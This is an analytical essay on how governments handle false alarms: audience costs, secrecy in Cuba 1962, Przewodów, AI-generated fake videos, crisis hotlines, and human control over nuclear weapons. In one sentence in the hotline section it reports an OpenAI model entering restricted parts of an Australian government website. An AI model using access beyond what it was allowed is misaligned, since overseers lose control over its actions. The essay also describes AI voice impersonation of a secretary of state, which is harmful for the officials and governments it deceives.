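Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political penalty for going to war. A leader deciding whether to retreat needs to know both. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) gave a similar scenario to 2,226 Americans recruited online. They varied whether the president used force and whether the president cited new information to explain a change of course.

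| What the president said | What the president did | New information cited | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

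A president who backed down from a threat without explanation was 22 points less popular than one who stayed out from the start. But a president who backed down after receiving new information was more popular than both one who never made the threat and one who carried it out. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who first tested this kind of excuse, found a smaller effect. Levy and colleagues report the earlier study's figures as 39 percent approval for backing down with new information and 33 percent for staying out, a gap that could be due to chance. Both experiments suggest that new information can cancel the penalty for backing down, but only one shows a clear gain in popularity.

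This is encouraging for a leader who learns that a report was false, but the experiments tested an unusually good excuse. Respondents read that new intelligence showed intervention was not in the country's interest and that military experts agreed. In a follow-up survey, either of these alone also reduced the penalty. Nobody in the story accused the president of inventing the new information, and the president's own agencies had not made the original mistake. A president who has to explain that a chatbot misread a cargo list is admitting carelessness as well as changing course, and voters might be less forgiving.

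A leader who wants to back down may also have only doubts to offer as a reason. Suppose the chance that the ship is carrying nuclear parts falls from 90 percent to 15 percent because an analyst can't find the item in the original document. In the example above, the president who had said nothing would now call off the boarding, while the one who had promised to stop the ship would go ahead. Doubt is a weaker excuse than proof of an error, and it is what officials are likely to have when time is short. Still, the wording of an explanation seems to help. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) found that presidents could reduce audience costs by presenting a retreat as in America's interest.

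### What historians find in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 that should have been easy cases for the theory, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear commitments, preferring phrases such as "grave consequences" that left them room to maneuver. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech. They also cared about national honor, whether or not the leader had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that were threatened did not seem to reason about American or Indian voters as the theory requires.

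Trachtenberg came to similar conclusions in a 2012 article, and argued in a later essay that President John F. Kennedy did not feel bound by his strong public language on Vietnam. But Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objected that if public threats don't bind leaders, it is odd that leaders try so hard to avoid making them. Some of Trachtenberg's own cases also fit the theory. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling in a dispute over Morocco, and his government suffered serious political damage at home when it settled for less. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a standoff between Britain and France in Sudan, the British prime minister went public and then could not make even minor concessions.

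Slantchev's point seems right. Careful leaders would make few clear threats and face few punishments, which is the record Snyder and Borghard found. But this is little reassurance in a crisis that starts with a false report, because a leader who believes the report has less reason to be careful.

India's border war with China in 1962 suggests that a government can also limit its own choices without threatening anyone, by persuading people of something untrue. In 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published diplomatic letters that portrayed China as a bully, and one account holds that the resulting public anger later prevented him from compromising. Snyder and Borghard disagree, because Nehru was already unwilling to compromise and Indians objected to China's conduct rather than to any inconsistency in his. But they also note that the public got its strategic information from the government,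 which wrongly expected to win.

When intelligence is false, the greater danger may be that a public statement persuades voters to want action. If a president announces as fact that a ship is carrying nuclear components, voters will want the ship stopped because they fear the cargo. Withdrawing the claim would remove that reason only for people who believe the correction. Leaders who have made such a claim may also press their agencies to support it, as Rovner describes in his work on politicization.

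### Cuba, October 1962: six days of secrecy

An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. Kennedy learned of the pictures on the morning of October 16 and announced the discovery on the evening of October 22. During those six days, he and a small group of advisers argued about what to do while most of Congress and the public did not know about the sites.

Kennedy's earlier statements put some pressure on him to act. On September 4, after a Republican senator publicized rumors of Soviet missiles, he had warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. On October 16 he half joked to his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. But the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the government had promised to act without saying how, so surveillance and a naval blockade would also keep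 the promise.

The delay gave the advisers time to change their minds. On the first day they talked mainly about air strikes. By the end of the week, further flights had found more missile sites, and the air force had told Kennedy it could not guarantee that strikes would destroy every missile. He chose the blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to turn his ships around. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet troops in Cuba also had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

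Secrecy also postponed the political pressure on Kennedy. Just before his televised speech, he briefed Senator Richard Russell, who urged him to assemble a force and "clean out that situation," according to Snyder and Borghard. If Congress had seen the photographs on October 16, Kennedy would probably have heard this advice from many people before he settled on an alternative.

However, the Soviets kept working on the missiles during the week. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, worried that the Soviet foreign minister would announce the deployment first, which could commit Moscow to keeping the missiles there. The secret nearly got out, and Kennedy had to ask newspapers not to print what their reporters had pieced together. Keeping such a secret for six days would be harder now that companies sell satellite photographs.

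The Cuban photographs were also genuine. The week of secrecy improved the response to a true report, so it isn't evidence that delay exposes false ones. Nobody can know what Kennedy would have done if he had spoken publicly on the first day. Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs never locked him into a position, although he and his advisers did discuss them.

### Przewodów, November 2022: a false report about a real explosion

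On the afternoon of November 15, 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. That evening the Associated Press (AP), citing a single unnamed US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. The AP withdrew the story the next day.

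Before the facts were known, Latvia's defense minister blamed Russia, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russian missiles had hit Poland and called for action. The governments that would have had to lead a military response were more careful. The Pentagon's spokesman said he had no information to corroborate the reports. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and called in the Russian ambassador, but its president, Andrzej Duda, said there was no conclusive evidence of who had fired the missile. President Joe Biden, at a summit in Indonesia, met allied leaders and then told reporters that the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its trajectory.

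The next day Duda and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile fired to stop the Russian attack. Polish experts later reached the same conclusion.

In this case, less than a day of restraint was enough for the evidence to overturn the first explanation. Investigators could check the claim quickly because they had wreckage on the ground and allied radar had been monitoring the area. A report about cargo in a ship's hold would take much longer to check. It also helped that allied governments could privately compare what they knew before speaking publicly.

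Poland's foreign ministry was accurate when it called the missile "Russian-made," because Ukraine also used Soviet-designed air-defense missiles. But many people would have taken the phrase to mean that Russia had fired the missile. Zelensky made a more certain claim, which was harder to withdraw. He insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, even after Duda and NATO had said it probably was, and only later acknowledged that he could not be sure.

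The restraint at Przewodów may be less impressive than it looks. NATO's leaders did not want a war with Russia, so they would have hoped for an accident and had good reason to question the first report. A leader who was already planning to confront Russia, or who had spent weeks promising to punish any attack, might not have looked so hard for another explanation.

### Fake videos as a source of pressure

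Unlike a false news report, which its publisher can withdraw, an AI-generated video may have no known author, and copies survive after fact-checkers expose it. In September 2026 a clip of an American aircraft carrier on fire spread with the claim that an Iranian missile had just hit it. Lead Stories found that the clip was AI-generated and had been online since at least March (*FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, 2026). Two months later, social media users shared an AI-generated video as proof of an attack on a carrier on November 3. Lead Stories reported that this video was also months old and that it had already debunked it (*Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier*, 2026).

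Many misleading clips are real recordings of other events. Full Fact found in *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old footage* (2026) that an October 2026 compilation of supposed US strikes on Iran combined fake material with older footage from Lebanon and Gaza. Software that detects AI-generated images would not flag the genuine footage, so a checker also has to establish where and when it was filmed.

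During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat reported that the video had about 700,000 views before a correction appeared beside it, and that several Indian news outlets had treated it as real. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited a fabricated front page of a British newspaper in parliament to praise his country's air force. Pakistani journalists exposed the fabrication. The mistake came too late to affect the fighting, but it shows that a senior minister can repeat a fake in an official statement.

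There is no good data on how quickly governments correct such material. They can be fast when they know the facts firsthand, as Central Command was when the claim concerned its own carrier. In May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, the local fire department denied within about half an hour that there had been an explosion. But a quick denial does not stop people from reposting a clip months later, and a hostile public may not believe a government that is at war.

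No military decision in either conflict is publicly known to have depended on a synthetic video, but governments rarely publish what leaders watched before a decision, so such cases may have gone unreported. Crude fakes have led to threats. In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. Israel's defense ministry replied that the story was false. Asif's message did not lead to a crisis, but he had made a nuclear threat before anyone had checked the report.

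The more likely danger is indirect. A fake video of a burning aircraft carrier could persuade millions of voters to demand retaliation, or convince people in the other country that their side was winning. A leader might know that the video was fake and still feel pressure to look strong.

### What a spokesperson can say

A government has reasons to speak within an hour of an alarming report. If it stays silent, rumors and fakes may spread in place of an explanation, and an adversary can give its version first. Early disclosure can also work well. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans, which made it harder for Moscow to blame Ukraine for starting the war. But that intelligence was right, and agencies had spent months assembling it from many sources.

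The research supports caution about making threats. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, presidents who gave no reason for changing course lost 22 points for abandoning a threat and 12 points for using force after promising to stay out. Presidents who cited new information when they broke a promise to stay out lost only 2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A government that begins cautiously can apparently still act if the alarming report proves true.

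However, those respondents heard a promise to stay out, which is also a commitment. Levy and colleagues note that a president who says nothing and then uses force might get a different reaction. They did not test this, and nobody seems to have compared silence with a holding statement (a short announcement that officials are still checking) or with a confident claim that later proves false. That comparison would be easy to run as a survey experiment and much closer to the decision spokespeople face.

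Until someone does, the few documented cases are the best guide. In 2022 the Pentagon's spokesman truthfully told reporters that he had nothing to corroborate the story, and his statement needed no correction the next day. Kennedy's September warning was firm but left open what he would do. If a ship seemed suspicious, a spokesperson could confirm that officials were examining a report about its cargo and say when they would next brief the press. The spokesperson should promise only an update, because promising a decision would create a new deadline.

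## Can hotlines stop a false alarm from becoming a conflict?

A government can talk privately to its rival while saying little in public. A crisis channel is a standing line or agreed procedure that lets rival governments or militaries talk quickly in an emergency. Officials can use one to ask about something alarming before acting on it, to warn of an accident, or to explain a movement that looks hostile. Asking is the hardest of these because the government does not already know what happened, as it would when reporting its own accident. It must reveal its suspicion and then decide whether to believe the answer.

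### The Moscow-Washington line of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send, decode and translate. Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter Khrushchev sent on October 26, 1962. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing urgent cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. On October 28, Khrushchev saved time by announcing on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles.

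The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened on August 30. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Messages traveled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The American machines were in the Pentagon. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated.

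Text was slower than speech, which was part of its appeal. A leader on the telephone would have to rely on a hurried interpretation and might answer in anger, and the two leaders could later disagree about what they had said. With a written message, translators could work from the exact words and advisers could discuss the reply. The two countries later added satellite links, fax and email, but continued to use only written messages.

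Leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. An American carrier launched aircraft toward the scene, and the crews of Soviet ships following the US fleet could have taken the launch for an attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin over the line that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt.

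Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, including military action, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, knowing that the Soviets would notice. The line let each government learn what the other wanted, but it did not stop them from threatening each other. A ceasefire took hold that day.

### Agreements to give notice

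In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1972 agreement gave their navies signals for close encounters and a yearly meeting to review incidents at sea. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notices around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the launch area and the expected landing area.

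Advance notice of a launch can prevent a false alarm, because the officers who see the launch are expecting it. Routine notices also give the staff practice. The notices have continued despite bad relations. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 but said it would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024, it warned Washington about half an hour before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine.

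A notice is useless if the recipient doesn't pass it on, as happened with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Governments are also slow to report alarms that embarrass them. Washington does not seem to have told Moscow about NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 before it reached the newspapers. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then wrote to Carter about the danger of such mistakes. The 1971 agreement arguably didn't require Washington to report the alarm, since officers had dismissed it within minutes, but Soviet forces might also have reacted to the sudden takeoff of fighters.

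### Washington calls and Beijing does not answer

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defense ministries in 2008. These hotlines have a poor record in emergencies. On April 1, 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

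On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China had canceled several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two sides agreed to resume them.

American officials complain that Beijing cuts off contact just when a misunderstanding is most likely. Beijing has several reasons for doing so:

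- **Protest.** China's defense ministry said that by using force against what it called a civilian airship, the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a call. Chinese officials tend to treat military contact as something that good relations make possible, whereas Americans want it most when relations are bad.
- **Deterrence.** American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast. A dependable hotline would make those patrols safer, and some Chinese analysts think it would therefore encourage them. They compare it to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.
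- **Authority.** China's defense minister does not command its forces. The Central Military Commission does, with Xi Jinping as chairman. An official who picks up the phone may know little about the incident and have no permission to discuss it.

The argument about deterrence is somewhat persuasive for collisions that patrols make more likely. It is much weaker for a false intelligence report, which could set off a crisis far from China's coast. The lack of authority is probably the hardest problem to fix, because installing another line does not authorize the person who answers it to say anything.

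The refusal in 2023 may have done little damage because the balloon was already down and the two countries' top diplomats had spoken the day before. A refusal would matter more if American forces were still on their way to a target.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The generals who direct military operations in India and Pakistan have had a hotline for decades, and their staffs normally use it every week. It had mixed results in 2025. After India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart. By Ghai's account, Pakistan brusquely turned him down and said a severe response was coming. Three days of drone, missile and artillery attacks followed.

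On May 10 the Pakistani director general called Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Within hours, each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire. The two generals spoke again on May 12, and the ceasefire held.

The hotline's contribution to the ceasefire is uncertain. American officials had been calling both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either did. Pakistan thanked him for mediating, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled the matter directly. In either case, the generals needed some way to set an exact time and pass it to their troops, and both had the authority to give the order.

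Even a hotline that is used every week doesn't help if nobody calls when an accident happens. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. Pakistan's forces tracked the missile without knowing whether it carried a warhead or whether others would follow. Pakistani officials complained that India had not told them at once. India publicly admitted the mistake two days after the launch.

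### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a trade-site article, quotes the White House fact sheet. The two governments' texts nearly match.

| | White House | Chinese government |
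|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alert line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. This is probably only a difference in vocabulary. But if American officials ever took the term to mean only the most powerful systems, China might consider an ordinary office chatbot covered by the arrangement while the United States did not.

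The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." That project is separate from the AI channel and has different people in charge. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first AI talks took place in September under the two countries' trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the AI channel.

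The military talks have continued. Officials from both sides met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A spokesman for China's defense ministry said the talks covered avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions a signed memorandum. A senior colonel who is deputy director of a regional bureau led the Chinese delegation. Officers at that level can write good procedures, but they are unlikely to decide whether to answer a call in a crisis.

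### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether that was the promised exchange. Bessent had said on November 10 that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue, the alert channel or the military memorandum. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Because the American wording was "by November," Washington could count the leaders' conversation or an earlier meeting.

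Bessent did announce one result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting contains nothing so specific. The pledge also would not have prevented the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every step.

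It is also not publicly known who answers the AI line or whether it is open yet. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the line, what either side would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

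Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the new emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The 1963 line also began with a short agreement, as supporters can fairly point out, but unlike the new one, that agreement specified the machines, the route and the backup, and engineers had the line running within ten weeks.

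### Would a false AI-written report count as an incident?

Neither government's text settles this. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Read literally, that description could cover an American chatbot whose false answer sends American forces toward a Chinese ship. But the incidents in the news when the leaders agreed on the channel were different, such as an OpenAI model that entered restricted parts of an Australian government website. Handling those incidents would require engineers on the line who can say what a model has done and how to stop it, whereas the ship case would require naval officers.

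Timing is a bigger obstacle than the definition. While officials believed the report, they thought they had discovered a smuggling operation, so they had no AI incident to declare. Once they learned of the chatbot's mistake, they could call off the boarding, and telling Beijing would have meant admitting that they had been about to board. An AI incident line would have been little use while the danger lasted, unless Chinese forces had already noticed the preparations and begun to react.

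The two governments could still make the hotline useful in such cases by agreeing that either side may use it to ask whether AI played a part in an unexplained military movement. The question might at least prompt someone to check where the report came from.

### Proving who is calling

A fake message could start the kind of conflict that hotlines are meant to prevent. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Officials said the attempts were crude and had failed, but the State Department still warned its embassies about them.

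An older hoax, which did not involve AI, did more damage. During the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then phoned Mukherjee, who told her he had not made the call. Pakistani officials said in their defense that the caller's number had looked genuine.

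Messages on dedicated lines are much harder to fake. The 1963 line used matching encryption tapes that each country delivered to the other, and its operators sent test messages day and night, so a stranger could not dial in. Leaders who use personal phones or commercial apps instead lose this protection. A minister who gets an alarming call can hang up and call back on the official line, which takes a few minutes and defeats most impostors. Officials can also agree on code words in advance.

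Even perfect authentication proves only who sent a message. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists, the United States said its targeters had relied on a faulty method and outdated databases, and had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Nobody doubted that this explanation came from Washington, but the Chinese government did not find it convincing. A government that sent armed men toward a foreign ship and then blamed a chatbot's error might get the same reaction.

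### Could a call have helped with the Chinese ship?

A similar false alarm occurred in July 1993, when the United States told China it had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China investigated and denied this, but American officials did not believe the denial. US forces followed the ship, which could not unload and waited for weeks in and around the Persian Gulf. Both sides eventually accepted an inspection in a Saudi port with American experts present, and the inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith, and the episode still angers people in China.

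Talking did help in 1993, since it led to an inspection without the use of force. But the denial itself didn't settle the question, because a guilty government would probably have denied the charge too. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components. Beijing will certainly deny the charge if it is false, and will deny it 95 percent of the time if it is true. A denial then lowers the chance of guilt only to about 49 percent.

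Beijing's response to a proposed inspection is more informative. Suppose it would agree in 60 percent of innocent cases but only 5 percent of guilty ones. Agreement would then lower the chance of guilt to about 8 percent, and a refusal would raise it to about 70 percent. An official who forgot that China might refuse on principle would read too much into a refusal. Beijing also may not know what a private shipper has put in a container.

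Asking China also carries risks. A guilty crew could throw the cargo overboard, or China could send a warship to meet its vessel. The report on the ship drew on classified intercepts, so a precise question might reveal which communications the United States can read. A vaguer question would protect the source but give Chinese officials less to check. American commanders could reasonably have decided to do everything they could on their own side before asking, and in this case checking their own report was enough.

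The case for a call is stronger later, if the checks leave real doubt and a boarding is about to begin. The United States has agreements with several countries that register many merchant ships, including Liberia and Panama. These allow it to ask for consent to board a suspect vessel and expect an answer within hours. It has no such agreement with China. A message like Johnson's in 1967 could have said that the aircraft near the ship were there only to support an inspection of its cargo. This might have stopped a nearby Chinese captain from treating the boarding as the start of a war, though it would not have shown the boarding team that the report was false.

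## When should leaders wait, and which rules make them wait?

Every check on an alarming report takes time, including asking a rival government about it, so a leader needs a way to decide when to stop checking and act. The usual method in decision theory is to compare how bad it would be to act on a false report with how bad it would be to wait on a true one.

Let *p* be the chance that the report is true. Acting on a false report causes a loss of *F*, and holding back when the report is true causes a loss of *M*. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because acting is a mistake only if the report is false. The expected loss from holding back is *p* × *M*. Acting has the smaller expected loss when

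*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that boarding an innocent Chinese ship would do 100 points of damage and letting nuclear components through would do 200. Here, unlike in the earlier example of a president's promise, boarding counts as a loss only if the ship is innocent. The leader should board only if the chance of guilt is above 100/300, or one third. After a single flag from the cargo-screening tool described earlier, that chance is only 8.7 percent, so the leader should wait. Waiting has an expected loss of 17.4 points, compared with 91.3 for boarding.

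These numbers are illustrative, and no leader could measure the real ones, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. At 8.7 percent, boarding is right only if missing the cargo would be more than about ten times as bad as boarding an innocent ship. Officials can debate whether it would be without putting a number on either mistake.

### What one more check is worth

The leader can also wait for a second check before deciding. If that check is as accurate as the tool and independent of it, then among the 1,094 ships the tool flagged, it would wrongly flag about ten innocent ones and miss just under five guilty ones. Boarding the ten would lose about 1,000 points and missing the others about 950, an average loss of 1.8 points per flagged ship.

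| Expected loss | If missing the cargo costs 200 | If missing the cargo costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Board now | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Let the ship go | 17.4 | 173.7 |
| Check once more, then decide | 1.8 | 9.6 |

If missing the cargo counts as a loss of 200 points, the check saves 15.6 points, so waiting is better when the delay loses less than that. The loss from delay might be very small. If the only danger is that the ship will get away during the check, the leader loses nothing by checking, because the alternative was to let it go anyway.

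A check is useless if no result could change the decision. If a second check repeats half of the tool's false alarms, a ship flagged twice has only a 15 percent chance of guilt. That is below the one-third chance the leader needs to act, so the leader would hold back whatever the second check found. Asking the same chatbot again can waste hours this way.

### Fear of blame

If the leader fears being remembered for ignoring the warning, and that fear raises *M* to 2,000, the threshold falls to 100/2,100, or about 4.8 percent. The report is no more likely to be true than before, but a leader who doesn't see waiting as an option will now order the boarding.

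Checking is worth more to this frightened leader. It saves about 82 points over boarding at once and remains the better choice unless the ship has roughly an even chance of escaping in the meantime. Fear of blame is therefore most dangerous when the leader also believes that time has run out. An aide who wants the boarding could get it by insisting on a deadline, without adding any evidence about the cargo, so the leader should question the deadline as closely as the report.

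Fear of blame can also make leaders cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. If voters think this way, a leader risks more blame for boarding an innocent ship than for missing a guilty one. But voters might be less forgiving of a leader who ignored a written warning.

### The case for speed

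In the calculation so far, waiting is the better choice because the evidence is weak and the ship is slow. Many military decisions allow less time. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away before a second satellite passes overhead. By Ratcliffe's account, the chance to capture Maduro lasted minutes, so a compulsory six-hour pause would have meant giving up the operation.

Waiting is dangerous during an attack because a missile defense crew and the people it is protecting may die before more evidence arrives. A rule that made every Patriot crew wait in 2003 might have saved the two friendly jets but led to more deaths than it prevented.

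Waiting can also give rivals an advantage. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. A force that needs an hour to decide will often be aiming at places its enemy has already left. An adversary can also exploit a predictable delay. If a government always waited 24 hours before using force, its enemy could plan to seize an island within 20 hours.

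Perhaps the best argument for speed is that fast analysis can leave more time for judgment. If a target will be in reach for six hours and analysis takes five, the commander has one hour to question the result, compared with nearly six if AI does the same work in ten minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that, during the Iran war, Maven took minutes to bring commanders information that used to take hours or days.

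Commanders may not use the saved time for checking. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the opening of the Iran campaign ran at more than double the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that Project Maven has since claimed 5,000 targets in a single day. These figures suggest the military used much of the saved time to find and strike more targets.

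### When delay is the worse mistake

Waiting is clearly worse than acting once the evidence is strong. After two independent checks, the ship is 90 percent likely to be guilty, and boarding it has an expected loss of about 10 points. A third check would reduce that loss by less than one point. Letting the ship go would have an expected loss of 180 points, so even a 1 percent chance that it escapes during the third check would add more expected loss than the check removes.

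Delay is also worse when the first step would do little harm if the report were false. If moving troops into shelters would cause 2 points of harm in a false alarm and prevent 200 in a real attack, the threshold for moving them is 1 percent. A report with an 8.7 percent chance of being true then justifies the shelters but not a strike. Following a ship or putting a boarding team on standby also does little harm, unless a rival mistakes the precaution for an attack.

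Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, where the case for waiting is strongest. If launching on a false warning would be 99 times as bad as wrongly waiting, leaders should be at least 99 percent sure an attack is real before they launch. Waiting is also less dangerous for a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines could still retaliate after an attack. Governments' most explicit promises about AI also concern nuclear weapons.

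### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The one-sentence promise sets no procedure, so a president who read a false AI-written warning and ordered a launch two minutes later would still have kept it.

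The U.S. Congress wrote a related principle into law in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." That principle applies to the steps after a president has decided. In the same section, Congress said AI could strengthen early warning networks, which supply the information a president uses to decide.

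The executive branch has promised more. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning as well as the launch order. If it means that a trained person must check the evidence before it reaches the president, it could gain some time. But it could also mean only that a person passes the warning on, as a human analyst did with the false report about the Chinese ship.

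| Text | Where a person must have control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Policy stated in law |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |
| US national report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision | Executive policy |

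None of these texts sets a minimum time or specifies what someone must check. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that nuclear-armed states had no agreed limits on how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to put human control into practice. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The term is vague, though the objection also suits a government that wants few limits.

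### The UN resolution of 2025

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) comes closest to identifying the problem of time. In its preamble, member states expressed concern that AI in nuclear command systems could lead to "shortened action and response windows" and that hallucinations and automation bias could contribute to accidental nuclear use. The operative part demands human control and oversight, urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on it and puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, but it contains nothing about lengthening the time to decide.

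The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

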